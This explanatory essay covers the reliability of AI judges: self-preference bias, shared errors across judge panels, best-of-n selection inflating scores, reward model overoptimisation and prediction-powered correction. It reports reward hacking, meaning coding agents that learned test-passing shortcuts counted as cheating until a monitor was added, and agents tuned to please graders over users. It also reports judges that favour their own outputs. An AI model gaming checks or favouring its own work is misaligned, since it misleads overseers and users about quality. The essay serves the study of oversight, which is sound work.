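*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals rebuilt from papers submitted to a conference, each labelled with the soundness scores the papers' reviewers gave. This should reduce the noise, though the standard is still expert opinion.

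### Grading what the judge can't solve

An AI judge can sometimes check work it couldn't do itself. For example, a model that could never factor RSA-260 can still check a proposed factorization by multiplying the two primes. But when an output comes without a certificate, meaning evidence that makes it easy to check, the judge may have no better method than to work out its own answer and compare.

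In *No Free Labels* (2025), Michael Krumdick and colleagues had people label 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect and compared the labels with the verdicts of model judges. Judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves. A judge could still look good overall, because it could answer many of the questions.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on hard questions. Suppose a judge can answer 90% of a client's questions itself. It correctly judges 95% of the answers to those questions, but only 60% of the answers to the rest, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. The worker is also more likely to be wrong on the hard questions, so the client needs the judge most where it does little better than guessing.

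Krumdick and colleagues found that AI judges do better when given a correct answer written by a person. The quality of that answer mattered more than the quality of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with human labels when given good reference answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

These models are old, but the principle still seems to hold. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), built a judge that explores a coding task and decides whether the hidden tests match the instructions. They scored it out of 100, penalising both missed cases and false alarms. Giving the judge the developers' own fix raised its score from 78.7 to 81.2, but its score for judging whether the instructions were clear fell from 92.3 to 90.8. A reference solution helps the judge work out what a test demands, but the judge has to read the instructions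 themselves to decide whether they are clear.

A reference answer, like any answer key, takes work to produce. Once the client's accountant has worked out the June balance, a cheap AI judge can use it to grade a thousand attempts at the same forecast. This is valuable for a benchmark, where many models attempt one task. It is much less useful to a client who wants one forecast, because there may be little left to delegate once the accountant has the right balance.

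### A judge's own work

A judge may prefer its own model's output because that output is better, so researchers have to compare the judge's preferences with people's to check for bias. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues made this comparison in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to be sure that this was bias.

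Hiding the author's name from an AI judge is of limited help, because the judge may recognize its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models could often do this. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own text better, the models also favored it more.

Patwardhan and colleagues saw a sign of the same thing in GDPval, whose grader, an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. The difficulty of grading strong models' work doesn't fully explain the gap. Such work is harder to tell from a professional's, and experts also agree with one another less about it, but the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement when it graded other companies' models.

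Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge for MKA partly to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They see no sign that the judge favoured OpenAI instead, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. But this is weak evidence. Astra scored only 1.6 points below the next model overall, so the judge could have inflated its score by a point and still ranked it last. Comparing the judge's errors on each company's work would be a better test.

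Ali and colleagues never count a system's assessment of its own work towards approving that work, which is the safest rule for a client.

### Several judges with the same blind spot

If AI judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98%.

Now suppose the judges are either all right or all wrong on 60% of the outputs, and make their errors independently on the rest. A panel of three is then right 84% of the time, and a panel of nine is right 87% of the time. Adding more judges can never raise this above 88%, because on those 60% of outputs the panel is no more accurate than a single judge.

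Real models share errors, as did the students who wrote Knight and Leveson's programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing independently on a four-option question would match a third of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

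Shashwat Goel and colleagues report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge's preference for its own work may therefore be an extreme case of a preference for work by similar models. A judge that would have counted the $1.2 million contract as January's cash will miss that error in a workbook, whoever built it.

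Asking one model several times is the weakest kind of panel. Repeated votes reduce random errors but don't correct a misunderstanding the model has every time. In the Qwen Team's tests, going from three votes to five raised the score for matching tests to instructions from 75.0 to 78.4 but slightly lowered the score for clarity.

The case for using panels of different models is stronger. Ballı cites one study in which a varied panel of small models beat a single large judge, and a warning from another that several judges working together can amplify a bias. In a check by Zeinali and colleagues, three judges from three companies agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, so they did not simply duplicate each other's judgments. A person should review the work when such judges disagree, though judges that agree may still share a mistake.

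### When the work aims at the judge

All these figures come from judges grading work that was not tailored to them, but agents' work often is. A company may train an agent on a judge's scores, or an agent may produce many attempts and submit the one the judge scores highest.

According to the Qwen Team, a checker should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable checker uses few enough resources to run as often as training requires. A faithful checker gives verdicts that reflect what the user really wanted. A robust checker remains reliable on unusual inputs, and even as the worker gets better at satisfying the checker. The team thinks most available checkers have two of these qualities.

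| Checker | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Fairly |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows of the table are too favorable. A judge that scores near chance on research proposals isn't faithful on that task, and people gave more wrong verdicts after a model had been trained to win their approval. But the table does show the particular weakness of model judges, which is that they can be right on average and still make errors that a worker can learn to find.

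Picking the attempt with the highest judge score tends to favor attempts the judge overrated, even if the agent wasn't trained on the judge's scores and isn't trying to fool it. Suppose the true quality of an agent's attempts averages 50 points, and the judge's score equals the true quality plus an error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The errors average zero across all attempts, so the judge looks well calibrated, but the top-scoring attempt is likely to be one that it overrated.

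| Attempts | Judge's score for the best one | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 |

Selecting still helps here because the true quality rises, but the judge's estimate of it gets steadily less accurate. A judge that chose the output therefore shouldn't also grade it. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts and used human preferences to measure whether its changes had helped.

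With stronger pressure the true quality can fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large scoring model stand in for the truth and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. They then chose or trained outputs to please the imitators. When they selected the best of many outputs, the true score followed the curve

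*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection had moved the outputs from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and then falls, while the imitator's score keeps rising. A client who saw only the second score would have no idea when to stop. Larger imitators allowed more optimisation before the decline.

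The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed checker can stay effective as the worker improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding it. The team's results support this. Agents trained on coding tasks learned to pass the tests through shortcuts that a developer would consider cheating. After the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor that watched how the agents worked, the rate of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate of tasks solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

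If both figures are shares of the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%. Anyone who compared the two agents by test results alone would have chosen the one that cheated. The 0.6% counts only the shortcuts the team knew how to recognise, so they expect to have to do this again.

Giving the judge different evidence can also help. The team found that a judge reading a website's source code could be swayed by its length, so they replaced it with one that opened the page in a browser and used it. The new judge was harder to sway. Similarly, changing an input in the Excel model and checking the June balance gives a judge more information than reading the agent's explanatory note.

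AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one person's impression, but it is what one would expect from the Qwen Team's argument.

### Correcting the average

A client who knows that a judge is biased can still use it to estimate how good an agent's work is overall, through a method called prediction-powered inference that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Ali and colleagues recommend the method for companies that can afford to have experts grade tens of outputs but not hundreds.

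The judge grades all *N* outputs, and experts also grade a random sample of *n* of them. Let *f*(*y*) be the judge's verdict on output *y* and *h*(*y*) the experts' verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimated pass rate is

θ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*y*<sub>i</sub>) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*y*<sub>i</sub>) − *h*(*y*<sub>i</sub>)].

The first sum runs over all the outputs and gives the judge's pass rate. The second runs over the sample and gives the judge's average error.

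Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 1,000 outputs. On 50 outputs that experts also graded, the judge passes 84% and the experts pass 70%. The judge's pass rate on those 50 is 14 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for the 1,000 is 80 − 14, or 66%.

The correction works however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random. If the client sends the experts only the outputs that look suspicious, the client will overestimate how much the judge inflates the pass rate. But a bad judge makes the estimate less precise. Using a judge improves on the expert verdicts alone only when it and the experts disagree on few individual outputs. In the example, the judge passed 42 of the 50 outputs and the experts passed 35. Suppose the experts failed nine that the judge had passed, and passed two that it had failed. The margin of error is then about 13 points either way, no better than with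 the 50 expert verdicts alone. If the only disagreements were seven outputs that the judge had wrongly passed, the margin would be about ten points.

The corrected figure is an average, so it doesn't correct individual verdicts. Nine of the 42 passes that were checked were false. At that rate, about 170 of the 800 outputs the judge passed would be bad, and the client wouldn't know which. A client with one spreadsheet learns from the method only how far to trust a pass.

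The method also treats the experts' verdicts as correct. If the experts overlook the same errors as the judge, the second sum omits those errors and the corrected rate is too high. When experts agree with one another little more than half the time, as the researchers in TASTE did before they talked, the corrected rate depends heavily on which experts the client hired.

The 14-point correction applies only to this judge grading this agent's work, and it stops being valid if the agent trains on the judge's scores. The agent's new outputs will then contain more of the errors that the judge misses, so the client needs a fresh sample from the experts.
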